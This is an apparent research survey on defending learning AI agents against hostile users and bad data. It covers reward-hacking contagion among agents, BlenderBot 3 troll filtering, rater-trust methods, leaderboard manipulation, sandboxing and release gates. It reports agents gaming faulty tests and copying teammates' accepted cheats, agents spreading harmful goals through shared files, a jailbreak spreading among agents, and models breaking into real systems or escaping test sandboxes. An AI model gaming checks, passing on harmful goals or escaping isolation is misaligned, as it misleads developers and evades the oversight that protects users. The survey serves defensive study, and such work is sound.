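Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that contact between agents will soon increase and could plausibly exceed contact that involves people. The memory survey mentions a 2024 simulation in which a jailbreak spread through up to a million agents as they chatted in random pairs. It also describes agents whose instructions contained harmful goals. Some of these agents passed the goals on through shared files after researchers had switched off their memory tool. If a developer protects the official memory but leaves a shared folder open, harmful goals can still spread through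 the folder.

### How cheating spreads between agents

In experiments, unlike on Moltbook, the researcher knows that every participant is a model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 agents and six leading commercial models.

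Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct solution always failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code and fail, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed their teammates' earlier code and labelled each piece accepted or rejected. Among agents who could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, one example made most of the difference:

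| Model | No cheat in view | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first row starts at 44%, well above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence in the instructions, 30 of 68 agents cheated without seeing an example, compared with 4 of 68 in teams whose instructions left it out.

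Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Most of the other results come from gpt-5.6-luna, which supplied about 80% of the agents, so the rates describe some models much better than others.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When a note was added to the file that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat is still working code that shows how to pass the test. Vaid didn't test whether deleting the cheat from the file would stop the copying.

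Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and a troll could do the same with his own agent. If game characters could read one another's records, a troll might need to corrupt only one character.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and none of the code was labelled. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

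When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final share was 12% instead of 30%. Timing made a large difference in the smaller teams, where 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat after a warning, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. A developer who lets agents learn from one another's work should therefore check that work before marking it as a success.

The habit didn't always last. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. In a different experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the shared file. Of these, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure fell to 39%, so the bad example had much less effect through the notes than within the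 conversation. This result covers only one handover between two programming problems, and Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would do lasting harm in a shared memory or in training data.

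## Filtering hostile users out of the training data

Meta's work on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to the public in August 2022, is one of the most detailed public records of how to filter live conversations for training. Meta found that filters work better when they consider all of a user's messages rather than each one separately. But the same filters did more harm than good when trolls passed off subtle abuse as harmless.

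### What the public said to BlenderBot 3

BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion parameters, could search the web and kept notes during conversations. Meta put it on a website for adults in the United States, and users agreed to let researchers use their conversations. Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and say what was wrong with it. According to Shuster and colleagues, a safety classifier and a list of suspect words checked each reply before the user saw it, and the bot changed the subject if either check flagged a problem. The same checks were applied to users' messages.

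Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that the deployment produced more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. They analyzed 227,637 of the conversations and counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this measure, about 30% of participants were adversarial, and they accounted for 26% of the conversations.

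That threshold is low. The average conversation had 23 messages, counting both sides, so two flagged messages were enough. In a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, one was enough. The adversarial group therefore probably includes people who lost their temper once or were curious about the bot's limits, as well as committed trolls.

Paid raters then judged about 13,000 messages, with three people rating each one and the majority deciding.

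| Raters' verdict | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Human message was good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Human message was inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot message was good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Bot message was inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |

Discarding every adversarial conversation would be crude. Nearly half the human messages in them were good, and many of the bad ones were only off topic or made no sense. It would also leave abuse in the data. There were far more standard conversations, so if the raters' sample was typical, they contained about a third of all the inappropriate human messages.

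People who behaved badly towards the bot still seem to have rated it fairly honestly. In standard conversations, the paid raters approved of 91.7% of the replies that users had liked, compared with 84.8% of the replies that users hadn't rated. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 80.9% and 76.6%. A thumbs-up was informative in both groups, though less so in the adversarial one. Developers who discard the ratings of everyone who swears will lose many honest ones, so it makes sense to judge users' ratings separately from their behaviour.

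Hostility also depended on publicity. Before the launch, Meta tested the bot with a small group of people recruited through advertisements, and far fewer of their conversations were adversarial. After the launch attracted press coverage, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive. A developer who measures hostility in a quiet trial may therefore underestimate how much filtering the public version will need.

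### A test with known trolls

Nobody can be sure which users of a real chatbot are trolls, so it is hard to tell how well a filter works. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with SafetyMix, a benchmark of simulated users in which the researchers decide who the trolls are. Each user supplies messages and labels them as safe or unsafe, and the task is to train a small classifier to tell the two apart. Helpers always label correctly, while the trolls come in several types.

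| Type of troll | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 80% reversed |
| Master | Hard to judge | 80% reversed |
| Lazy | Ordinary | 80% random |
| Safe | Ordinary and hard to judge | All "safe" |
| Unsafe | Ordinary and hard to judge | All "unsafe" |
| Gaslight | Hard to judge and all abusive | All "safe" |

Paid workers wrote all the messages for an earlier project. To produce the ones that are hard to judge, they were asked to try to fool a classifier, for instance with abuse that contains no swear words.

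In each experiment, half the users are helpers and half are trolls of one type. The training set has only 200 messages, about ten from each user, because the task would otherwise have been too easy. With standard trolls, about 80 of the 200 labels are false. Few services would face such a high proportion of false labels, so the results are more useful for comparing filters than for predicting how much damage trolls would do to a real chatbot.

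### Filtering by message and by user

The filters have no list of correct labels to consult, so they look for labels that don't fit with the rest:

1. Divide the training messages into several groups. Set one group aside, train a classifier on the others, and use it to predict the labels in the group set aside. Repeat this until every message has a prediction.
2. Compare each prediction with the label that the user gave.
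3. Remove suspect data. A message filter removes every message whose label disagrees with the prediction. A user filter removes everything from a user whose labels disagree too often. A combined filter removes the worst users entirely and then removes individual suspect messages from the rest.
4. Train the final classifier on what is left.

The classifiers in step 1 also learn from false labels, but they can be useful as long as true labels outnumber false ones. Ju and colleagues tested the final classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The error rates below give equal weight to safe and unsafe messages, so random guessing would have an error rate of about 50%.

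| Filter | No trolls | Standard trolls | Lazy trolls | Safe trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| By message | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft trust score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

The user filter did worse than the message filter against standard trolls. It can remove a troll's correct labels along with the false ones, and it loses about ten good messages each time it mistakes a helper for a troll. The combined filter did much better than either because it can use a higher threshold for removing whole users and then remove the remaining false labels individually.

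Even the combined filter removed a lot of good data. It caught 83% of the standard trolls' false labels, but only 54% of the messages it removed had false labels. In a set of 200 messages with 80 false labels, it would remove about 66 false labels and 57 true ones, leaving 77 messages, of which about 14 would be mislabelled. Losing that much good data is worthwhile when half the users are trolls, but when there were no trolls, the same filter raised the error rate slightly, from 4% to 5%.

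### Why subtle abuse got through

Every filter in the table raised the error rate against gaslight trolls, who send only subtle abuse and label it safe. The rate was 21% with no filter and 28% with the combined filter. Ju and colleagues suggest that the problem may come from difficult messages combined with one-sided labels, since the training data contained no subtle abuse with the correct label.

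The filters look for disagreement between a user's label and a classifier's prediction. If every example of subtle abuse is labelled "safe", the classifier learns to predict "safe" for subtle abuse, and its predictions match the troll's labels. The message filter caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' messages, and 71% of the messages it removed were correctly labelled. Some of these correctly labelled messages were probably ordinary abuse that helpers had marked unsafe, and removing them would leave the final classifier with even fewer examples of abuse.

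The user filter caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and removed nothing that was correctly labelled, yet the error rate rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues don't explain why. The tiny training sets may have made the results erratic, but so many different filters failed that chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Real chatbots face a similar problem. People don't label their own messages as abusive, so Ju and colleagues treated every message in the BlenderBot 3 data as if its sender had marked it safe. To catch subtle abuse, a filter needs some correctly labelled examples from a source that trolls can't influence, such as paid raters.

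### A trust score worked by hand

User-level trust can also be a matter of degree. Ju and colleagues' soft method gives each message x a score:

**score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the user's other messages)**

- f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's own label. If the classifier thinks a message is 55% likely to be unsafe and the user called it safe, f(x) is 0.45.
- g is the average of f over the user's other messages, which serves as the user's record.
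- α sets how much the message itself counts compared with the record.

Suppose α is 0.4 and the filter removes any message that scores below 0.5. Two users send the same borderline message, for which f(x) is 0.45.

| Sender | Record | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with a good record | 0.90 | 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.90 | 0.72 | Keep |
| User with a bad record | 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.30 | 0.36 | Remove |

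The filter doesn't use the record if α is 1, so it removes both messages, and it uses only the record if α is 0. Ju and colleagues describe α = 0 as the setting that ignores the record, which contradicts their formula. The example above follows the formula.

The launch report on BlenderBot 3 may explain the contradiction. Shuster and colleagues describe the score as the message's own trustworthiness plus α times the sum of the scores of the user's other messages, and in that version α = 0 does ignore the user's record. However, adding up the scores would be a poor choice for a public service because no score can be negative, so an account could gain trust just by sending more messages. Averaging the scores avoids this problem.

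Ju and colleagues also tried the soft score on 527 human messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations, using an existing safety classifier to judge the messages. Taking the user's record into account identified bad messages more accurately than judging each message alone. The sample was small, and the correct answers came from raters who had decided whether each message was a good response. The test therefore measured how well the filter found poor messages of any kind, including harmless nonsense, rather than how well it found trolls.

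### Filtering the ratings

To make BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model. They tried training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, with and without a filter that dropped all the votes of anyone who disagreed too often with the model's predictions. They also tried votes from paid raters.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' votes | 80.7% |
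| Users' votes after filtering by user | 82.0% |
| Paid raters' votes | 88.8% |
| Paid raters' votes plus filtered users' votes | 89.2% |

Filtering improved results by 1.3 percentage points, while paid ratings did much better with only about 23,000 ratings, compared with 94,000 from users. The comparison favours paid ratings because paid raters also supplied the correct answers for the test and may share tastes that users don't. It still suggests that a developer with a limited budget should spend some of it on paid ratings rather than rely on a filter alone. Paid ratings also give the developer a standard that trolls can't vote on.

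The researchers then trained a smaller, three-billion-parameter version of the chatbot on different parts of the deployment data. They used the reward model to estimate the share of its replies that people would consider good.

| Data added to the training | Replies the reward model rated good |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| All human messages | 79.0% |
| All bot messages | 84.2% |
| Bot messages users had voted on, good and bad | 85.1% |
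| Bot messages the reward model rated good | 90.3% |
| Bot messages the reward model rated good or bad | 90.4% |

Adding all the human messages lowered the score, but trolls were probably only part of the reason. Even a polite user's messages are often wrong for the bot to say, as with the shopkeeper trained on its customers' requests. The run also included existing public dialogue data, which had already lowered the score slightly, to 82.9%, before the researchers added any human messages.

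The reward model helped most by rating replies that nobody had rated. Users had voted on only about 4% of the chatbot's messages. A reward model trained just on users' votes raised the score to 89.5%, nearly as high as one that also learned from paid ratings. But the main reward model both chose the training examples and graded the results, so these scores probably overstate the improvement. The overlap between the chatbot's replies and ones written by experts, which was measured separately, rose only from 16.5 to 17.5 in the best run in the table.

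### Learning from bad replies

Instead of deleting a bad reply, a developer can train the model to avoid it. Xu and colleagues did this with a method called Cringe loss. For each word fragment in a bad reply, the method picks another fragment that the model also considered likely. In simplified form, training then tries to reduce:

**L = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)**

Here s⁻ is the model's score for the fragment in the bad reply, s⁺ is its score for the alternative, and σ is the same function as in the earlier formulas. L is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the alternative's score is 2 higher, and 2.13 when the bad fragment's score is 2 higher. Training therefore has the strongest effect on bad fragments that the model is likely to use.

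This method did little for general quality. Adding bad examples to the good ones raised the reward model's score by only 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers used the method to stop abusive replies, the model learned what to avoid but not what to say instead. They then tried teaching it a stock reply, such as a suggestion to change the subject.

| Training of the three-billion-parameter chatbot | Replies rated good | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
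|---|---|---|
| Original version | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| Good and bad examples chosen by the reward model | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| The same, plus unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| The same good and bad examples, plus one stock reply to unsafe messages | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| The same, with varied stock replies that name the topic | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| The same, with stock replies as bad examples in harmless conversations | 90.4% | 99.6% |

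Training the chatbot on unsafe replies as examples of what not to say often made it incoherent. Teaching it one stock reply made it safe but almost useless, because it gave that reply in harmless conversations too. The last version worked best because it also learned when not to give a stock reply. Optimus, the later defence against poisoned conversations, similarly combines harmless replacements with training against abuse.

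These safety scores may overstate how safe the bot is, because they come from a classifier that Meta had retrained on conversations from the same deployment. On that deployment data, the retrained classifier scored 98.4 on a scale that combines precision and recall, compared with 51.4 for the old one. The old classifier scored low partly because it had screened the bot's replies during the deployment, so it was being tested on unsafe replies it had already missed.

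Retraining on new attacks is still worthwhile because the next classifier needs to learn from those misses. But retraining can also weaken older defences. The retrained classifier did about as well as the old one on three of the four older test sets, but its score on the fourth, which contains deliberately difficult messages, fell from 86.2 to 78.7. Developers should therefore rerun the old tests after every update.

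### How much better BlenderBot 3x was

Xu and colleagues trained the full model in three rounds, using the reward model and the new safety classifier to choose good and bad examples. They also applied a strict user filter, which left out apparently good examples from users who had produced unsafe messages. Paid raters judged 94.4% of the new model's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

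The public's reaction was similar but less clear. In live use, people gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new model's replies and 2.12% of the old model's, and a thumbs-down to 1.40% of the new model's and 1.63% of the old model's. They rated the new model repetitive or nonsensical slightly more often than the old one, although the numbers were small.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can improve by training on conversations with a public that includes many hostile users. It is much weaker evidence that the user filter helped, because the researchers didn't train a full model without it for comparison. The paid raters also judged only replies in safe conversations, so the 94.4% doesn't show how the model dealt with trolls.

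### Newer ways to weigh raters

The newer studies of user-level trust mostly concern ratings, and give unreliable people less weight instead of removing them. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability w that a rating is correct:

**w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]**

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to the rating being correct, and η is the rater's reliability. Suppose p is 0.3, so the model favors the opposite choice. Then w is 0.79 if the rater's reliability is 0.9, but 0.10 if it is 0.2. In the second case, training mostly pushes the model towards the choice opposite to the rating. The method then updates each rater's reliability to reflect the average w of their ratings.

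Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a collection of ratings from 227 people. The method raised Llama 3's win rate against another model's answers from 36.7% to 41.1%, and Mistral's from 28.8% to 31.8%. When they added false ratings to another dataset, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. They warn that the method could fail if the model starts out badly misaligned, because it would then rate the wrong people as reliable. An agent that trolls had already corrupted might likewise treat the honest users who could correct it as unreliable.

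In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) compare raters with one another and give more weight to comparisons on which reliable people agree. On MultiPref, this raised Llama 3's win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% and a Qwen model's from 50.8% to 52.0%. The method works best when several people have rated the same pair of answers, which is hard to arrange on a chat service, where usually only one user sees each reply.

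Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, allow a rater's trust to become negative, so that someone who always lies becomes a useful source. If R is the quality that the system is trying to learn, the chance that rater k prefers option i to option j is:

**σ(α_k [R(i) − R(j)])**

Reversing the sign of R and of every rater's α_k leaves this probability unchanged, so the ratings alone can't show whether most people are honest and a few are lying or the reverse. The method assumes that reliable raters outnumber hostile ones, and in simulations where they did, it found the right answer about 99% of the time. On a public service, a troll could create enough fake accounts to outnumber honest users, and the system would then learn the opposite of what honest users wanted. The researchers tested the method on simulated robots, not chatbots.

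None of these three studies tested real users who were trying to corrupt a chatbot. The largest language model Cao, Huang and their colleagues trained had eight billion parameters, and the people in their data were annotators, not the public. Their results make user-level trust more plausible for current models but don't show how well it would work against an organized attack.

### New accounts and patient attackers

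A filter can't reliably identify a hostile user from a new account, because the account has no record. Huang and colleagues found that most of the people with the lowest reliability scores had rated very little, so the method didn't have enough data to judge them. A strict filter could therefore exclude sincere newcomers, but loosening it would let in every fake account until it had misbehaved.

Cao and colleagues got their best results by starting with a reliability of 0.9, but they were dealing with ordinary errors, not with people who could open new accounts. A public service would be safer if it started newcomers near the middle of the reliability scale and limited how much they could contribute until they had a record.

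A patient attacker can build up a good record before sending a bad message. In the example with α at 0.4, a user whose other messages average 0.90 can send a message with f(x) at 0 and still score 0.54, enough to pass. Raising α to 0.5 would stop that message but would also make the record less useful for judging borderline ones. A developer could instead reject any message whose f(x) is below a set minimum, however good the sender's record is.

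Having to build up a record of honest ratings slows an attack. Suppose the attacker's honest ratings score 0.90 and his false ones 0.05, with α still at 0.4. To keep his false ratings above the cut-off, he needs about 7.5 honest ratings for each false one. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, in which one user's votes changed a model for everyone, the attacker supplied 200 examples. He would now need about 1,500 honest votes as well, and casting all 1,700 would take one account 85 days at 20 votes a day. Fake accounts could share the work, and a program could cast the honest votes.

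An attacker can also copy normal voters. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes a test that compares each user's votes with the usual pattern on Chatbot Arena. The test caught attackers who voted at random when their favoured model wasn't involved, but missed those who followed the public ranking. To catch them, the researchers proposed publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who copied it would stand out. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the ranking less accurate for honest visitors. They concluded that such defences can raise the cost of an attack but can't prevent it.

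### Whose messages filters remove

Filters can also remove sincere people who write differently from most users. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters that developers use to clean training text and found that 13 were more likely to remove text in African American Language than text in White Mainstream English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African American Language and frequently gave it lower scores.

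Judging users by their record could make this much worse. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of messages in standard English and 20% of messages in a dialect, and the filter drops anyone with more than three flags in ten messages. If the errors are independent, the filter will drop about 0.1% of sincere users who write in standard English and 12% of those who write in the dialect. The dialect writers are then more than a hundred times as likely to be dropped, although their messages are only four times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

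Better training data can reduce the bias. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on five English dialects. One filter flagged harmless requests in dialect too often, while another missed harmful ones, so a dialect could also help a troll get past a filter. The researchers traced the bias to training data that was mostly standard American English, and removed the bias by balancing the dialects in the data. A developer can look for the same problem by having people who know the dialect read a sample of what the filter removed.

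Honest minority opinions are harder to protect because they can look just like trolling. If most players enjoy a gruff shopkeeper but a tenth sincerely find him rude, that tenth's votes will differ from the model's predictions, and a user filter may drop them all. Huang and colleagues' method tends to treat disputed comparisons as ties and exclude them from training. On MultiPref, this raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. Some of those disputes were probably careless mistakes, but others may have been real differences in taste, which the model then couldn't learn.

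Many sincere people are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) found that one rater had scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a set of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A filter meant to remove noise would therefore also have made the overall standard stricter. Demographic and personality traits explained little of the inconsistency, and the paper leaves open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better model.

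A strict filter can also leave too little to learn from. One of Kongsilp's judges accepted an attempt only if the user had given a clear verdict on the result. For the first two weeks, this kept the model close to one trained on the true outcomes in four of five runs. The lessons stayed accurate after that, but there were few of them, and by day 60 the model had fallen to the level of one that judged its own work.

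## Closed trials, delayed updates and rollback

Some hostile data will get past any filter, so developers also need to limit the damage it does. Sandboxing, or running an agent inside set limits, covers four measures that developers can use independently.

| Measure | What it stops | What it lets through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit who meets the agent | Attacks from people outside the trial, and harm to them | Faults that only a bigger or more hostile crowd would find | Time, and less varied data |
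| Limit what the agent can touch | Actions outside the limits, whatever the agent has learned | Insults, lies and bad choices within the limits | A less flexible agent |
| Delay what it learns | Lessons that take effect before anyone has checked them | Jailbreaks, and bad data that the checks miss | Known mistakes continue until the next update |
| Keep a way back | A fault that lasts after its discovery | All the harm before its discovery | Storage, and the honest lessons learned since |

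### Playing against the public without learning from it

The AI system OpenAI Five controlled all five characters on a team in Dota 2. It trained by self-play (playing against copies of itself) and beat the world champions in April 2019. A few days later, OpenAI let anyone play against it online for four days. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one bot and wanted to find out whether they could also beat the new system.

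*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five and won 42, or 0.6%. However, 3,140 of the system's wins came from people quitting, sometimes before the fighting had begun. Excluding those games, people won about 1%.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human victory came after 459 games. Players pooled what they had learned on forums, and 29 teams won at least once. One team won ten games in a row, nearly a quarter of all human victories. ONE Esports reports that this team avoided large fights, spread its attacks across the map and made heavy use of invisibility, which the system handled badly.

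These tactics spread from player to player, but OpenAI Five could not learn them from the public games because it trained only on self-play. This also explains how one team could keep winning with the same strategy. OpenAI may have updated the weights during the event, since the training run ended on 22 April, the day after the event closed, but any update would still have come from self-play.

OpenAI lost little by ignoring the public's games, which totaled 10.7 years of play according to GamesBeat. Self-play could produce that much within hours, but chatbot makers have no similar substitute for conversations with the public.

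Training on the public's games could also have taught the system bad habits. A system rewarded for winning would have received full credit for whatever it did before its opponents quit, so a group of trolls could have reinforced bad play by quitting right after it.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game usually played between two people. It learned first from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the rankings, then by playing other versions of itself. In 2019 it played ranked games on the European servers. Its opponents had agreed to take part but didn't know which of their matches were against AI. *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, a notice from the game's publisher, Blizzard, told players that AlphaStar would not learn from these matches.

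| Version of AlphaStar | Ranked games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on human games | 90 | Better than 84% of ranked players |
| After 27 days of further training | 180 | In the top 0.5% |
| After 44 days | 90 | Won 61 games; better than 99.8% of ranked players |

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports the rankings, and Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports the 61 wins. People therefore won about a third of the final games, far more than against OpenAI Five, though the last version of AlphaStar faced mostly strong opponents.

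Anonymity made it hard for players to plan an attack on AlphaStar, but the anonymity lasted for only 50 games. Scientific American reports that some players noticed three accounts with exactly the same number of games, watched recordings of their matches and saw moves that were nearly impossible for a person. DeepMind then spread the games over more accounts.

Most opponents didn't know whom they were playing, so the results don't show how AlphaStar would cope with people who studied it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this. *AlphaStar*, a forum post by a longtime viewer of the game, says that when playing one of the game's three factions, the system relied on early attacks that were easy to stop if a player expected them. This is one viewer's opinion, but repeated play would probably expose this kind of weakness.

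DeepMind also found a way to learn from hostile opponents without involving the public. It trained agents called exploiters to find weaknesses in the main agents, which then practised against them. For much of its training, a main agent met each past opponent with a probability proportional to:

**(1 − x)^p**

Here x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent, and p sets how strongly training concentrates on the hardest opponents. If p is 2, the agent meets an opponent it beats half the time 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. The exploiters' tactics affected the main agents' weights, but only by teaching them to win, because the reward was the match result and the exploiters could not change how the game decided it.

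### Learning in private worlds

An agent can also learn in a world closed to the public. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays in many kinds of 3D virtual world and talks with its user. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent improved in worlds generated by another model, Genie 3, using only its own experience there. Training this way prevents trolls from influencing what the agent learns, but gives it no practice in dealing with them.

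In October 2026, four Google DeepMind agents finished Minecraft in 27 hours. They wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters, died 605 times and used an estimated $520 of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. 凤凰网's *菜就多练？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says they played in a randomly generated world and divided the work among themselves without instructions to do so. The deaths did no harm in a test world. On a server like 2b2t, other players would have set traps and given false directions, so the result is weak evidence of how the team would do there.

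There seems to be no published trial of an agent that learns from live players in a large multiplayer game. The nearest project is Google DeepMind's work with EVE Online. Scarr (2026), in *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test*, describes it as research on long-term planning, lasting memory and continual learning, but reports goals rather than results from live play. EVE would be a hard test for an agent with a lasting memory because its rules allow scams.

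### Letting people in gradually

Small trials can miss trolls. If one user in 10,000 is a determined troll, a trial with 1,000 randomly chosen people has a 90% chance of including none. Publicity then makes the real audience more hostile than the trial group, as Meta found with BlenderBot 3. Microsoft's pre-launch tests of Tay also missed the weakness that users later exploited. Developers should therefore ask some participants in a closed trial to attack the agent, as Anthropic did with its shop.

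After the trial, the developer can give each new version to a small share of users first. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and a new version has a fault that appears in one conversation in 1,000. If everyone gets the new version, about 1,000 conversations a day go wrong. If only 1% of users get it, about ten go wrong, which is still enough for the developer to notice the fault.

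Even if only a few people get the new version, a troll using the old one can corrupt the next version if the developer trains on conversations from the whole service.

### Limits that something enforces

DeepMind capped AlphaStar at 22 distinct actions in any five seconds to keep the contest fair. A separate layer of software enforced the cap, so AlphaStar could not exceed it no matter what it learned. LIGHT's vetted replies limit its agent in the same way, and a minimum price would limit the hypothetical shopkeeper.

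Fixed rules can't improve with experience. In OpenAI Five, scripts decided the order in which characters bought equipment. ONE Esports quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as calling the scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training". Trolls can't corrupt a fixed rule, but once they find a flaw in it, they can exploit that flaw until someone rewrites the rule.

A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions gives much less protection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is standard for such tests, Anthropic ran them without its released models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so safety depended heavily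 on the isolation. Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented the incidents.

Nobody noticed the open connection for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after the company searched about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed an incident from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

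The same outside company had built all four tests, so one supplier's mistake affected several models. A developer can catch this kind of error by having a simple program try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each run, and cancelling the run if the program succeeds. The developer should also log outgoing traffic with software the agent can't control. A learning agent needs a similar check to confirm that messages from the public can't reach its training data without being screened.

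Correct configuration isn't always enough, because a sandbox has to withstand deliberate attempts to escape as well as accidents. According to Anthropic's July account, OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute was not a leak, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

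### What a release gate can detect

A release gate is a set of tests that an updated model must pass before the public gets it. If a fault appears in a fraction q of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n test conversations is:

**1 − (1 − q)^n**

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/q.

| How often the fault appears | Test conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
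| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

A model that shows no faults in 3,000 test conversations could still fail in almost one conversation in 1,000, which would affect almost 1,000 conversations a day on the service that handles a million. The calculation also assumes that the test detects every fault. With a detector that misses a third of them, like the one Weeks and colleagues used, the developer would need about 4,500 conversations instead of 3,000.

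Most agents already have some faults, so the gate usually has to show whether the new version is worse than the old one, which takes more testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fault's rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 2,300 conversations with each version.

Faults with a rare trigger are much harder to find. Suppose a troll has taught the shopkeeper to insult players who mention a certain guild, and the shopkeeper does so in three-quarters of those conversations. If only one test conversation in 100,000 mentions the guild, a gate with 3,000 conversations has about a 2% chance of producing an insult. But if a tester writes three conversations that mention it, the chance is over 98%.

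A studio can therefore improve the gate with little effort by testing every name in its game. For 2,000 guilds, three test conversations about each would total 6,000. These tests wouldn't find a trigger that isn't on any list, such as an unusual phrase the troll invented.

Frequent updates leave less time for testing. A computer can run 3,000 conversations within minutes, but reading them at two minutes each would take a person 100 hours. To finish within Cursor's five-hour update cycle, 20 people would have to read the whole time. Some effects also take days to appear, such as a change in how long people keep using an agent.

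Small changes can also add up. If each update makes the shopkeeper rude in another 0.1% of conversations, a comparison with the previous version will probably miss the change every time. After 100 updates, or about three weeks on a five-hour cycle, it would be rude in an extra 10% of conversations. To catch this, the developer can also compare each new version with an older one that people have reviewed thoroughly.

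### Returning to an older version

Restoring an old model is easy if the developer has kept it. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. Reverting can also be a routine part of development. OpenAI Five took ten months to complete 180 days of training, partly because its developers sometimes went back to an earlier version.

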